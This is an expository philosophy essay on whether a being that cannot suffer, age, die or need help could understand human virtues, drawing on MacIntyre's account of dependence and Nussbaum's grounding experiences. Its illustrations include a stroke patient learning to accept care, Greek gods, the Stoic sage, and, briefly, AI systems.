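# Can a being that cannot suffer, age, die or need help understand human virtues?

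## What would it mean for an invulnerable being to understand a virtue?

Courage, patience, mercy and gratitude are virtues, traits that make someone a good person. Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to explain such traits by looking at what human life is like. Two recent philosophers, Alasdair MacIntyre and Martha Nussbaum, put human weakness near the centre of the explanation. On their view, people start life helpless, fall ill, depend on one another and die, and many virtues are good ways of living with these facts. If they are right, a god whom nothing can hurt, or a machine that needs no nursing, might know every fact about human beings and still fail to understand their virtues.

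Suppose a retired builder who has always disliked favours loses the use of his right side after a stroke. His daughter has to cut up his food, and a nurse has to wash him. For months he is vile to both of them. He won't ring the bell until it is too late, and he never thanks them, because that would mean admitting that he depends on them. Slowly, he gets better at accepting help. He asks in time, and he lets his daughter see him with soup on his chin. He notices that the nurse always turns away to fold a towel when he would least like to be watched, and one day he thanks her for it.

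An invulnerable observer has never needed anyone to lift a spoon for it and never will. It can describe his damaged artery, and perhaps predict to the day when he will start ringing the bell. It might still not understand why the thanks were hard for him, or why folding the towel was kind when it did nothing for his health. Or it might understand all of this and have no use for the lesson he learned.

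### Virtue, flourishing and the point of a virtue

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* defines a virtue as an excellent trait of character that is deeply rooted in the person who has it. Thanking someone once out of embarrassment would not make the builder a grateful man. He would have to notice kindnesses routinely and care about them even when nobody was checking.

The Greek word *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness" or "flourishing", means a life that goes well as a whole, which is different from a cheerful mood. A man whose friends all secretly despise him may feel cheerful without flourishing. Philosophers in Aristotle's tradition hold that human beings need the virtues to flourish, or that exercising the virtues is a large part of flourishing.

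The point of a virtue is the human problem or need that makes the trait worth having. Courage has a point because people can come to harm and some things are worth the risk. In *Non-Relative Virtues*, Nussbaum (1987) attributes to Aristotle the idea that questions of virtue usually arise where people must choose and the choice is somewhat difficult. Not every part of life presents such a problem, and she cites his example that there is no virtue for listening to attractive sounds. She also reports his view that gods lack the experience of limits that gives a concept such as justice its point.

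Even if gods do not need justice, it does not follow that they cannot understand it. A lifelong teetotaller does not need a hangover cure but knows what it is for. Anyone who thinks it does follow has to explain why virtues are unlike hangover cures. One possible reply is that the teetotaller has at least had headaches. A being that has never experienced anything like humiliation or helplessness may be unable to tell a good response to the builder's situation from a bad one.

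### Four conditions that come apart

"Invulnerable" can mean at least four things: free of suffering, of ageing, of death, or of dependence. Dependence here means needing particular others in order to live, to learn to reason or to live well. For this puzzle, an invulnerable knower is a being that can grasp facts and reasons but is free of at least one of these four vulnerabilities.

In myth and fiction, a being can be vulnerable to suffering, aging or death without being vulnerable to all three. Prometheus cannot die, but he suffers as an eagle eats his liver every day. Tithonus ages forever because his lover won him eternal life but forgot to ask for eternal youth. Tolkien's elves do not grow old, but a sword can kill them. An immortal being that loves mortals will also outlive them, so being unable to die does not protect it from grief.

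The same thing happens outside stories. A few children are born unable to feel pain, and they bite their tongues and walk on broken ankles without knowing it. They depend on their parents more than other children do, because their parents have to check them for injuries. Nussbaum also separates mortality from the need for food, drink and the help of others. She considers both essential to human life, and says specifically that an immortal being's values and virtues would be too different for it to share in the human search for the good.

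This matters because different virtues depend on different conditions. The builder's lesson depends on his need for help and hardly at all on his mortality. If he were immortal but still had the stroke, he would need the lesson even more. An immortal who feels pain can still be brave, although he can never give his life for anyone. So the claim that invulnerable beings cannot understand the virtues is too coarse to assess until someone specifies which condition is missing and which virtue is supposed to depend on it.

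The usual candidates are invulnerable in different ways. The Greek gods neither age nor die, but they do suffer. The God of classical theism, the perfect and unchanging creator of medieval philosophy, cannot suffer, age, die or need help. The Stoics, who held that virtue is the only real good, described a sage, an ideally wise person who ages and dies but regards nothing that happens to him as a true harm. Some living people lack pain or fear but age, die and need help like anyone else. AI systems are the hardest to place. They do not grow frail, but people disagree about whether any of them can suffer, and they need engineers and electricity, which may or may not be the relevant kind of need.

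### Six things "understanding a virtue" can mean

"Understand" is at least as ambiguous as "invulnerable". Someone who denies that the observer at the builder's bedside understands gratitude could mean that it cannot refer to gratitude, cannot recognise instances of it, cannot explain its point, does not know what the relevant experiences are like, is not moved by it, or does not have it. Each of the arguments about gods, sages, painless people and machines bears on only some of these six claims. If a god has no use for courage, we have reason to doubt that it is courageous, but that alone is no reason to doubt that it could explain courage to students.

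*Referring to a virtue* is the least demanding kind of understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes "linguistic understanding", competence with words and their meanings, from the kinds of understanding that epistemologists mostly study. A speaker can have this competence while knowing little about the thing named. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could tell them apart. Nussbaum allows something similar for virtue words. On the account she takes from Aristotle, certain experiences determine what a word is about, and these can belong to other members of the speaker's linguistic community. This leaves open whether a being that shares none of those experiences could count as a member.

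*Recognising instances* means being able to tell a grateful man from a merely polite one, or to see the kindness in the folded towel. Someone can be very good at this and bad at theory. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, describes Julie, who always does the right thing because she responds to the features that make it right. If asked why she did it, she may say only that it was the right thing to do. Sliwa also thinks that experience improves this skill in particular. A woman who has worked in a hostile office may notice small slights there that her colleagues miss, without having become any better at arguing about them.

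*Explaining its point* is the sense for which philosophers have the most exact account. Alison Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, defines moral understanding as understanding why some moral claim is true. Call the claim p and the reason for it q. In the builder's case, p might be "he ought to thank the nurse" and q "she spared him embarrassment when nothing obliged her to". To understand why p, a person must judge that p and that q is the reason, and must also be able, to at least some extent and in the right circumstances, to do six things:

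- follow someone else's explanation of why p;
- explain why p in her own words;
- conclude from q that p, or that p is probably true;
- draw the matching conclusion p′ from a reason q′ in a similar case, say that of a porter who pretends not to have heard the builder crying;
- supply q when given only p;
- supply q′ when given only p′.

Hills had set out these abilities earlier, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Since people have them to different extents, understanding comes in degrees. It also requires truth, so if the builder owes the nurse no thanks, nobody can understand why he does. And people can be wrong about whether they understand. Hills separates understanding from knowledge because either can occur without the other. A man whose dying friend asks for help to end her life may learn what to do from a priest he rightly trusts, without grasping the reasons. Conversely,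 someone may read about Pol Pot's millions of victims in the one accurate passage of a bad textbook. Hills thinks the book is too unreliable for him to know from it that Pol Pot was evil, but that he can still understand why Pol Pot was evil.

Nothing on the list mentions pain, age or need, so at first sight a being with no body could have every ability on it. If it has trouble, it will probably be with the two abilities that concern similar cases. A being with no sense of humiliation might have learned the explanation for the towel by heart and still misjudge whether the builder owes thanks to a nurse who does everything correctly but talks over his head while she does it. Hills allows for this when she remarks that a person may lack certain kinds of experience that are essential to good judgement, and may then do better to take someone else's word. She does not say which experiences these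 are.

Sliwa thinks the whole list is too narrow. She takes moral understanding to be the ability to know right from wrong, however one gains that knowledge, and argues that Hills cannot explain what first-hand experience contributes. Her main example is George Orwell's description of an execution in Burma. When Orwell saw the condemned man step aside to avoid a puddle, he grasped, without reasoning his way to it, the wrongness of cutting short a life "in full tide".

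The example is a good one, but it is weaker evidence against an invulnerable observer than it may seem, because Orwell was not the one about to hang. He was a witness, and a god can be a witness too. But he was struck partly by the likeness between the prisoner and everybody else present, and a god could not have thought, "He and we were a party of men walking together". Sliwa also holds that one person can pass moral understanding to another by telling them enough, which gives an invulnerable being a second way to gain it. Her disagreement with Hills matters less once recognising and explaining count as separate achievements. Julie can recognise without being able to explain much, and Hills's list remains a fair measure of the ability to explain.

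*Knowing what the experiences are like* is experiential knowledge, the kind one gets by being in pain or afraid. In *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, Vanello (2025) asks why a historian's expertise cannot replace the testimony of a Holocaust survivor. He answers that people who have suffered a grave wrong can come to understand what it is like to rebuild their sense of who they are around it, and that this pain is part of what made the act wrong. A stroke wrongs nobody, so the argument applies to the builder only by analogy, but the analogy is close because he too has to change his sense of who he is, and come to see himself as a man whom other people wash. Vanello accepts that people who have never suffered sexual harassment can acquire the concept, identify cases and explain why it is wrong. By listening, they can also get some way towards knowing what it is like. Nor is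 having the experience enough by itself, because some sufferers never draw anything general from it.

*Being moved by it* is different again. In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) imagines a selfish nutritionist who can explain in detail how undercooked chicken made his partner ill, but sees no reason in her illness to look after her. In the moral version, a hedge fund manager knows that raising the price of a vital medicine would be wrong and can explain why, but concludes that he should do it anyway. Dishaw argues that this manager is badly motivated and also fails to understand. He compares him with a second manager, who concludes that he should not raise the price but gives in to greed. Only the first has failed to see how the wrongness bears on what to do. An invulnerable observer could fall short in either way. It might explain the nurse's tact perfectly but see no reason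 in it to treat anyone similarly, or it might see the reason but not be moved by it.

Some philosophers see a closer connection between explaining a virtue and being moved by it. Belkoniene (2024), in *Moral understanding*, argues that the grasp involved in moral understanding is a kind of knowledge rooted in moral appreciation, which he connects with the virtues and with feeling. *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* defends the related view that feeling can ground the understanding of moral truths and principles better than reason alone. If either view is right, a being that felt nothing would struggle even to explain a virtue, however fluent its answers. Dishaw's managers are some evidence against this, since one of them explains the wrong impeccably but gives it no weight.

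*Having it* means possessing the virtue itself. This takes more than being able to explain it, since a coward can speak well about courage. Whether it also requires being able to explain the virtue is disputed. Hills thinks that full virtue involves using one's own moral understanding to decide what to do, so the man who simply obeys his priest falls short even if he does right. Julie, with her shrug, looks like a counterexample. An invulnerable being faces a more basic difficulty. Gratitude is a response to help, and a being that nobody can help will never have occasion for it. Such a being could perhaps still be disposed to be grateful, but it is hard to say what would make that true of it.

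## Why does MacIntyre think dependent animals need the virtues?

Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish philosopher who died in 2025, argues in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) that people need the virtues because they are animals who learn to think only with other people's help. A being that nobody can help would have little in common with the people he describes. In *After Virtue* (1981), the book that made him famous, MacIntyre had tried to explain the virtues without relying on biology. By 1999, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*, he no longer thought that possible.

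MacIntyre begins by complaining that moral philosophers, from Plato to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century, hardly mention illness, injury or the need for help. When sick or disabled people do appear in their books, it is usually as recipients of healthy people's kindness. An essay in Church Life Journal quotes MacIntyre's description of these healthy people as "continuously rational, healthy, and untroubled", and points out that his criticism applies to Aristotle as well as to modern philosophers.

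MacIntyre thinks that leaving out dependence has distorted moral theory as well as limiting its examples. A philosopher who starts with a healthy adult weighing her options skips the twenty years in which other people taught her to weigh them. He is then likely to overlook the traits those people needed to help her and the traits she needed to accept their help.

### How a child learns to reason

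MacIntyre holds that dolphins have reasons for what they do. A dolphin chases a fish in order to eat it but, as far as anyone can tell, does not ask itself afterwards whether that reason was a good one. A very young child is in much the same position. To flourish as a human being, she has to become what MacIntyre calls an independent practical reasoner, someone who can judge her own desires and reasons for acting. She may still ask for advice, but she can explain why she took it.

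A child has to learn to stand back from her desires. A three-year-old who wants the scissors doesn't consider whether she should have them, and somebody has to teach her that wanting them doesn't settle the question. MacIntyre observes that a child at first behaves well to please her parents. Good parents then have to teach her that what will really please them is for her to do what is best, whether it pleases them or not.

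She must also learn to picture alternative futures. A baby lives more or less in the present, while an adult choosing a trade has to imagine several lives she might lead and judge which are realistic. Adults can damage this ability by telling a child that she has no choices, or by letting her believe that she can be anything. Finally, she must learn to weigh reasons, which means putting them into words and dropping the bad ones. People usually learn this when someone asks them "why?" and doesn't accept the first answer.

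Nobody can know in advance how a child will turn out, so parents whose care depended on her turning out well would leave her without the security she needs to experiment and fail. MacIntyre concludes that parental care has to be unconditional if it is to work. He takes the parents of seriously disabled children as his models of good parenthood, because their care most plainly does not depend on results.

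### Debts that nobody can add up

Families, schools, workplaces and neighbourhoods are, in MacIntyre's phrase, networks of giving and receiving. People get help from them, mostly early in life, and are later expected to provide it. He insists that nobody can calculate exactly what they owe, because the people someone must help are often not the people who helped her. A woman whose mother sat up with her when she was ill cannot do the same for her mother after her death, but she can sit up with a feverish neighbour. The amount of help may also differ, and there is no common measure for comparing teaching a child to read with washing an old man.

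*Flourishing in the Rarámuri-Pogótuame* gives an example from the Rarámuri, an indigenous people of northern Mexico. In their practice of *kórima*, a person shares food knowing that he will one day be out in the hills with nothing, and that other Rarámuri, not the ones he fed, will then feed him. *Kórima* is sometimes translated as "alms", which Enrique Mireles, a Jesuit missionary, explains is a mistake.

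MacIntyre's networks differ from insurance because they have to include people who will never be able to give anything back, while an insurer turns away customers who can never pay a premium. Bielskis (2012), in *The Political Implications of Alasdair MacIntyre's Claims of Dependent Rational Animals*, thinks this imbalance is valuable in itself. People who give to whoever is in need, without expecting a return, are less likely to slide into tribalism or a mafia's idea of justice.

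MacIntyre does not think that buying and selling can replace these relationships. Adam Smith remarked that we rely on the butcher's self-interest for our dinner, not on his benevolence. MacIntyre imagines a regular customer who finds the butcher on the floor with a heart attack, sees that he can't buy meat there today, and goes to the shop across the road. The customer has broken no rule of the market, but he has ruined his relationship with the butcher, including the commercial part of it.

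Disabled people belong to these networks on the same terms as everyone else. Mendonsa (2023), in *A. MacIntyre's Views on Animal Rationality*, stresses MacIntyre's idea that disability is a scale on which everyone has a place, and that people move up and down it during their lives, often without warning. Someone at the healthy end who speaks of the disabled as "them" is mistaken, because disabled people are "us" as we were as infants, or as we may be after a fall from a ladder.

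The people who provide care have power over the people who receive it, and MacIntyre accepts that their relationships can be used to dominate and deprive. This is one reason why a network of care needs people with the right character, not just good organisation.

### Giving, mercy and learning to receive

MacIntyre's thesis in the book, reproduced on the research site For Work / Against Work, is that to flourish, people need both the virtues that make them independent reasoners and the virtues that enable them "to acknowledge the nature and extent of our dependence on others". The first group includes familiar virtues such as justice, courage and temperance. He calls the second group the virtues of acknowledged dependence, and he finds the usual vocabulary inadequate for describing them.

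MacIntyre needs a word for giving that is both owed and ungrudging, because "generosity" normally means giving more than one owes and "justice" means giving exactly what one owes. The closest he finds is the Lakota word *wancantognaka*. InfoVaticana's *Who is my neighbor?* (2025) describes it as the virtue of people who recognise their responsibilities to family and tribe and express them in ceremonies of "uncalculated giving", thanksgiving and remembrance. MacIntyre's own term is "just generosity". A person who has it gives out of real regard for someone in need, does not measure the gift against what she has received or expects to receive, and considers it unjust to refuse. MacIntyre also wants her to work and save, since otherwise she will have nothing to give.

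Just generosity starts within a person's own community, but people outside it can also be in serious need. MacIntyre therefore adds *misericordia*, the virtue of responding to another person's grave distress as if it were one's own, which extends to anyone whose need is urgent enough. He takes it from the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, whose analysis of mercy raises the separate question of whether a being that cannot be distressed could have this virtue. MacIntyre says that *misericordia* has a place among the virtues whether or not one accepts Aquinas's theology, and an essay in Church Life Journal emphasises this point. The essayist mentions that neighbours he had never met ran to help when he was seriously hurt in a boating accident.

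MacIntyre thinks that receiving help well takes virtue too. It takes gratitude that does not become a burden, courtesy towards people who give gracelessly, and patience with people whose help is not much good. The builder with the stroke has to learn all of these. He can easily be grateful to the nurse who folds the towel, but he finds it harder to be civil to the one who talks over his head, and harder still to be patient with a brother who visits faithfully and spills the tea. All three virtues require him to be truthful about needing help.

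### The man who prefers to forget

MacIntyre's example of somebody without these virtues is the *megalopsychos*, or great-souled man, whom Aristotle admired. He deserves great honours and knows it. He is glad to do favours but ashamed to receive them, because Aristotle considers the receiver inferior to the giver. He remembers what he has done for others but not what they have done for him, and dislikes being reminded of it. MacIntyre sees in this an illusion of self-sufficiency that is common among the rich and powerful. In his preface, he contrasts it with a prayer in which Aquinas asks to share gladly with people in need and to ask others humbly for what he needs himself.

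Curzer (1991), in *Aristotle's much maligned megalopsychos*, defends the great-souled man. He wrote before MacIntyre's book appeared, but he was answering critics who included MacIntyre, who had called the portrait "appalling" in an earlier work. Curzer points out that Aristotle repeatedly credits this man with every virtue, so readers should look for a reading of the odd remarks that does not make him a boor. He makes two suggestions about the remark that the man forgets favours. The man may be unhappy that he needed help but not that he got it, which is compatible with gratitude. And he forgets a favour only once he has repaid it, usually with something bigger. Curzer thinks the man's aim in repaying more is to benefit the original giver, and that leaving the giver in his debt is a side effect.

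Curzer's first suggestion is partly right. The builder can hate needing the nurse and be grateful to her, and learning to separate these two feelings is a large part of his progress. But Aristotle explains the displeasure differently. He says the great-souled man wishes to be superior, which is a concern about rank.

The second suggestion is weaker. Aristotle says that the magnanimous man returns more than he received, but the claim that he forgets only afterwards is Curzer's addition. A more serious problem is that the defence works only for benefits that can be fully returned. A man can answer a loan of horses with a larger loan, but he cannot give the woman who taught him to speak more than she gave him. If he may forget only what he has returned, he must remember what he received in childhood for as long as he lives, which is what MacIntyre wanted him to do.

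### What other people know about us

Someone who avoids thinking about his need for others also cuts himself off from a source of knowledge about himself. MacIntyre thinks that people judge themselves poorly when left alone. They overrate their own qualities, hold on to childish wishes, and plan for futures that will not happen. A manager, for example, may feel patient even when he is not, so he cannot confirm his patience by looking inward, and his staff are better judges of it.

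Adults usually rely on friends to catch their mistakes in reasoning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of MacIntyre, when a friend asks someone to explain what he did, he first has to work out his motives and then describe them in a way that makes sense to the friend. Sometimes he finds that he can't, and he learns from that. So adults never completely stop depending on others for their ability to reason, even after they have learned how.

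MacIntyre goes further and claims that people with severe disabilities can correct mistakes that healthy friends would miss, probably because the friends make them too. In one of his examples, someone who meets a person with a badly disfigured face may find it hard to attend to what she is saying. If he is honest, he will realise that looks have always affected his judgement of other people's arguments and characters, and that he has overvalued a pleasing appearance, including his own. Bielskis calls this need to learn from disabled people far more demanding than the liberal ideal of tolerance and legal protection, which can leave a person's own values unchanged.

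MacIntyre also discusses people who may be unable to speak or respond much to others. He says that those who look after them can learn what it is to be entirely responsible for someone else's welfare. Everyone was once this dependent as a baby, so a carer may learn what her own parents did for her.

### Objections from care ethics and disability

Care ethics is an approach to morality that starts from relationships of care instead of rules or individual character. The American philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, is one of its leading figures. She and MacIntyre agree on much, and he cites her work. Kittay (1995) observes that everyone goes through at least one period of utter dependency, that people in that state need a lasting relationship with a carer, and that who provides the care often matters as much as the care.

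Kittay's work also suggests an objection to MacIntyre. In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, she criticises theories of justice that tie a person's dignity to independence and value care mainly as a way to get disabled people as much autonomy as possible. MacIntyre seems open to the same criticism. He gives dependence an honourable place in human life, but in his account people depend on one another largely to become independent reasoners, and a woman with a profound intellectual disability will never be one. It is also less plausible to say that she is "us" at another time, because a healthy reader was once a baby and may one day have dementia, but he has never been in her position and will not be.

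MacIntyre answers that the flourishing of the least capable members is an important index of how well a whole community is doing. This does not quite meet the objection, because an index is useful for what it indicates, and the woman's parents presumably do not care for her as an index of anything. *Why Care for the Severely Disabled?* (2014) also criticizes MacIntyre's reasons for such care, rejecting three of the four it identifies as inadequate and judging the fourth promising but incomplete.

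MacIntyre's account of parents may offer a better answer. If children can learn to reason only when someone cares for them unconditionally, their parents must be people who would have kept caring even if the children had been severely disabled. Parents who would have abandoned a severely disabled daughter were never offering her brother unconditional care either, although he may never find out. This makes caring for her part of the same practice that produces independent reasoners. But this answer still explains her claim on others partly by what such care does for her brother, so Kittay would have reason to remain dissatisfied.

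She also disagrees with him about who does the work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that MacIntyre always discusses child-rearing in terms of the mother and doesn't explain why. Uncalculated giving looks less attractive when it always falls to the same people, and a daughter who leaves her job to nurse her father may be poor herself when she needs care. *Kórima* seems fair because everyone walks in the same hills and may need help there. *Understanding Dependency in the Work of Eva Feder Kittay and Alasdair MacIntyre*, a University of Waterloo thesis, contrasts their remedies. Kittay wants governments to pay for the support of people who care for dependants, whereas MacIntyre relies on medium-sized communities. He distrusts the modern state, which he sees as a place where interest groups bargain.

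MacIntyre could reply that, on his account, just generosity binds everybody, so a son who leaves all the nursing to his sister is acting unjustly. But that will not help the sister much if the son doesn't care. Shrader-Frechette (2002), in *Natural Rights and Human Vulnerability*, makes a related point about Afghan widows who lived by baking bread, and officials who came to close one of their bakeries. MacIntyre denies that there are natural rights, and she argues that an ethics without them is unlikely to protect people like these widows. They already knew that they depended on one another, but they lacked a claim that would hold against men who did not acknowledge depending on them.

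These objections seriously weaken MacIntyre's politics and, to a lesser extent, his account of what we owe to people who will never reason for themselves. They do much less damage to his explanation of why human beings need the virtues, since Kittay also begins from the fact that people cannot live without care.

### Could an outsider follow the explanation?

In the book, MacIntyre asks why it matters what humans share with other intelligent animals and why moral philosophers should attend to vulnerability and disability. He does not ask what a god or a machine could understand, so any conclusion about a being without human needs is an inference from his answers.

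His central argument can be put in four steps:

1. Human beings flourish only if they learn to reason about what to do.
2. They learn this, and keep it up, only if other people care for them without calculating the return.
3. People give and receive such care reliably only if they have certain traits, among them just generosity, *misericordia* and the ability to accept help well.
4. So human beings need those traits in order to flourish.

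A reader does not obviously need to be human to understand MacIntyre's explanation. A beekeeper can know why a hive needs a queen without needing one himself. MacIntyre's own approach supports this, since he spends a good part of the book on how dolphins flourish and expects to get it right. If he can understand what is good for a dolphin, an intelligent dolphin could presumably understand what is good for him, and so might a god. Such a being could follow the explanation and put it in its own words, which are abilities Hills includes in moral understanding.

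MacIntyre does set one condition on understanding other minds, which is contact with them. He thinks that people learn what others feel and think by dealing with them, responding to them and noticing how they respond in turn, and he extends this to our knowledge of other animals. On this view, a god who never left Olympus would be at a disadvantage compared with one who came down and dealt with people. But contact doesn't require having the same needs. A trainer who works with dolphins every day comes to know them well without ever needing to catch a live fish.

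A sceptic could make a stronger case from MacIntyre's account of childhood, but that account does not show that a being needs a childhood to understand the virtues. It describes how one kind of animal becomes able to reason about how to act, through years of care. MacIntyre does not conclude that a being that never had a childhood would lack this ability, or would be unable to understand the virtues that childhood requires, and his argument does not support that conclusion. Similarly, a being created with a perfect command of French could speak it without having learned it from other people, as humans do.

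The point about correction rests on people's mistakes about themselves, and an immortal being that feels no pain could make such mistakes too. It would then need critics, so it would still depend on others and have some use for honesty and for taking criticism well. It would avoid this need only if it could not be wrong about itself, which is a much stronger condition than being unable to feel pain. It is a separate question whether a machine's reliance on the people who build and correct it is dependence of this kind.

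MacIntyre criticizes the great-souled man for thinking he is self-sufficient when he isn't. The criticism would not apply to a god who thought the same about itself, because the god would be right and would have no debts to forget. So the great-souled man shows how badly somebody can misjudge these virtues when he hides his own need from himself, but his case is no evidence about an outsider who has no needs.

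An invulnerable outsider does not seem able to count itself among those who need care. A woman feeding her paralysed father can think that someone once did this for her and may have to do it again. An invulnerable being feeding him could think this about her but not about itself. This does not show that she understands something the outsider cannot, because she does not remember being fed as a baby. She knows about it because she has been told or has seen other babies, and the outsider could learn of it in the same ways. Her debt for that care gives her a reason for caring that the outsider lacks, but it does not show that the outsider cannot explain why she cares.

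Adult illness is different because people remember it. MacIntyre gives no rule for telling when gratitude has become a burden, or how much patience an incompetent helper deserves, and it is hard to imagine a useful one. The builder gets better at judging these things over months of having his food cut up by different people, some of whom do it badly. A being that had only ever given help would have to learn to judge them by watching his face and listening to what he told it. MacIntyre's argument does not settle how well it could learn this way.

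## How does Nussbaum tie the virtues to death, the body and need?

While MacIntyre starts from the way human beings grow up, Nussbaum starts from problems that people face however they grew up, and the first on her list is death. She wrote *Non-Relative Virtues* as a working paper in 1987 and published it the next year. She was arguing against relativism, here the view that a list of virtues only reflects the customs of the place it comes from. Several prominent defenders of virtue ethics, including MacIntyre in *After Virtue*, had connected the virtues with relativism, although she grants that none of them clearly endorsed it. The connection worried her because a reformer who wants to condemn slavery needs a standard that does not come from the slaveholders.

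### Problems first, names later

Aristotle usually opens his discussion of a virtue with the word "concerning" and the name of some part of life. Nussbaum thinks most readers have missed how much this matters. Aristotle first picks out an area in which more or less everybody has to choose and act, then asks what it would be to choose and act well there. The virtue is whatever the answer turns out to be. Courage, on this approach, is the reliable disposition to act well when one fears serious harm, above all death. This thin definition leaves open whether a brave man ever runs away, which a full definition would have to settle.

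According to Aristotle, the Greeks once went around armed and thought courage meant waving swords. By his own time, their idea of courage was more inward and more concerned with the good of the city. For Nussbaum, these are two answers to the same question of how to deal with death, so one can be better than the other. Everyone has to answer it in some way. A man who won't see a doctor because he can't bear to think about dying is already dealing with death, and probably badly.

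Two other virtues in Nussbaum's table of Aristotle's virtues show why she identifies the area of life first and names the virtue last. For how people take slights and injuries, Aristotle calls the virtue "mildness of temper". He apologises for the name, and Nussbaum thinks he should, because using it prejudges the question against a Greek who believed in avenging every insult. For a person's attitude to her own worth, he calls the virtue "greatness of soul", the quality of the man who prefers to forget favours. Nussbaum agrees with the critics that this name is more Greek than universal. But she treats Aristotle's portrait and Christian humility as rival candidates for the same virtue, which has no neutral name. On her account, MacIntyre and Aristotle are talking about the same thing when they disagree about the great-souled man, which a relativist could not allow.

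Epoché Magazine's *A Problem Based Reading of Nussbaum's Virtue Ethics* (2018) points out another advantage of this order. "Generous" is already a compliment, so starting with the word assumes that the trait is good, while starting with the problem of dividing possessions among people assumes much less. The writer adds that he is not being generous when he gives his little brother suits he has outgrown, because he didn't want the suits and so had no problem to solve.

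That last step seems wrong, or at least un-Aristotelian, since Aristotle thinks a generous man gives gladly. A trait can answer a problem that people generally have even if those who have the trait don't feel the problem every time. If the problem only has to be real for somebody, an invulnerable being might learn what a virtue is for by studying the people who have the problem.

### Thunder and courage

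Nussbaum uses Aristotle's example of thunder to answer the worry that people who disagree about what courage requires might be using one word for different things. People hear a noise in the clouds and name it before anyone knows what it is, so at first they have only a thin definition, "that noise in the clouds, whatever it is". Later, some say that Zeus makes the noise and others say that it comes from rapidly heated air. One side is right, and they are disagreeing about the same thing, because both are using the word for the noise they heard.

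Nussbaum calls the experiences that fix what virtue words refer to "grounding experiences". For justice, she cites the early Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who said that people would not have known its name "if these things did not take place", apparently meaning injustices. A farmer whose brother has cheated him of half the harvest may have no theory of justice, but he now has a subject for one, which is how the grain should have been divided.

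A meteorologist who has been deaf from birth has never heard the sound that gave thunder its name, though she may have felt a window rattle. She can still talk about thunder, and she can give a much better full definition of it than most people who hear it. If virtue words worked exactly as "thunder" does, the puzzle about invulnerable beings would be close to solved, because a being could lack the grounding experience of a virtue and still know what the virtue is.

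But Nussbaum, speaking for an imagined objector, describes a difference between defining thunder and defining courage. People who hear thunder have experienced the thing they want to define, while people who fear death have experienced only the circumstances that call for courage and may never have encountered courage itself. So even if everyone faces the same problem, there may be no single right response to it.

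She accepts part of this. A shared question does not guarantee a single answer, and she is willing to accept a small number of accounts of a virtue. One account may also take different local forms. Friends in England and ancient Athens, for example, follow different customs when they visit each other, but in both places they wish each other well. She still expects argument to rule out many answers. Her example is a law in the Greek city of Cyme that made a man accused of murder automatically guilty if his accuser could produce enough witnesses from the accuser's own relatives.

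This difference between thunder and courage helps the invulnerable being in one way and hurts it in another. It helps because fear doesn't teach anyone courage. A terrified man learns from his terror that he has a problem, but he has to learn what to do about it some other way, often by watching people who handle it better. An invulnerable being can watch them too. The difference hurts because checking an account of courage means judging whether it describes a good way to live with danger, and danger is hard to live with partly because of how it feels. The deaf meteorologist can check a theory of thunder with instruments, without asking how thunder sounds. Lacking the experience is therefore a greater handicap with courage than with thunder, unless other people's reports can make up for it.

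### Eight things that human beings share

An anthropologist might object that people share no grounding experiences. How people fear death depends on whether they expect paradise or nothing. Even bodily desire varies: Nussbaum cites the French historian and philosopher Michel Foucault, who found that the Greeks attached little moral importance to the sex of a person's partner but worried a great deal about self-mastery. The Stoics went further and argued that babies learn to regard pain as bad from the adults who rush to comfort them.

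Nussbaum considers this the really serious threat to her position. She finds the Stoic story about babies highly implausible, but she accepts that nobody has an experience free of interpretation. She relies on overlap between cultures. In Sophocles' *Antigone*, the heroine dies for burying her brother against the king's orders. Modern audiences find much of the play strange, including its conception of death, but they can still be moved by it and argue about what she should have done.

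This concession makes it easier to argue that an invulnerable observer could understand human virtues. If understanding Greek courage required fearing death exactly as a Greek did, no modern reader could understand it. Nussbaum thinks partial overlap is enough for a serious argument about virtue, which leaves the question of how much overlap a being needs and in which parts of life. She offers eight features of common humanity as starting points and invites others to add or remove some.

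| Feature | What Nussbaum has in mind | Vulnerability or dependence? |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | Everyone faces death and, after a certain age, knows it | Yes, death |
| The body | Hunger, thirst, desire and the five senses | Yes, bodily harm and the need for food |
| Pleasure and pain | An aversion to bodily pain that nobody has to learn | Yes, pain |
| Cognitive capability | A natural desire to understand | No |
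| Practical reason | Planning a life and asking how one should live | Not as she describes it |
| Early infant development | Hunger, loss and a baby's sense of its own helplessness | Yes, dependence above all |
| Affiliation | Fellowship, friendship and love | Partly, since people need one another |
| Humour | Some room for play | No |

MacIntyre would dispute the entry for practical reason, because he thinks people acquire it only through other people's care. Otherwise the list divides fairly evenly, and different invulnerable beings would lack different parts of it. Mortality is the only feature the Greek gods clearly lack. They eat, make love, feel pain when wounded, and laugh at one another. In the myths, even Zeus was once a baby, hidden in a cave and fed by a goat. A mind without a body or a childhood would lack much more, although it could still want to understand things and wonder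 what to do.

Two of the entries on Nussbaum's list are easier to know from outside than they look. Nobody alive has experienced death, so what Nussbaum calls mortality must consist of facing death and knowing that one faces it. An immortal could know that human beings face death and are aware of it, but could not know this about itself because it would be false.

In discussing the body, Nussbaum starts from physical need rather than from how desire feels, because people who have long gone without may stop wanting what they need. A woman who has lived for years on one meal a day may sincerely say that one is enough, because her experience has made the need harder to see. A nutritionist who has never gone hungry may know better. Nussbaum quotes a paper on undernutrition to show that the body's requirements vary little between ethnic groups. An account of just distribution has to respect facts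 like these, and a god could learn them as easily as the nutritionist did.

### Virtues that people might outgrow

Nussbaum traces a different objection to Karl Marx, that some virtues exist only because something has gone wrong. Without private property, for example, nobody would have possessions to be generous with. Aristotle thought this was a reason to keep private property. Marx instead thought that the leading virtues of his own society, including justice and generosity, were responses to a defective economic system, and that people would no longer need them once communism had removed the defects.

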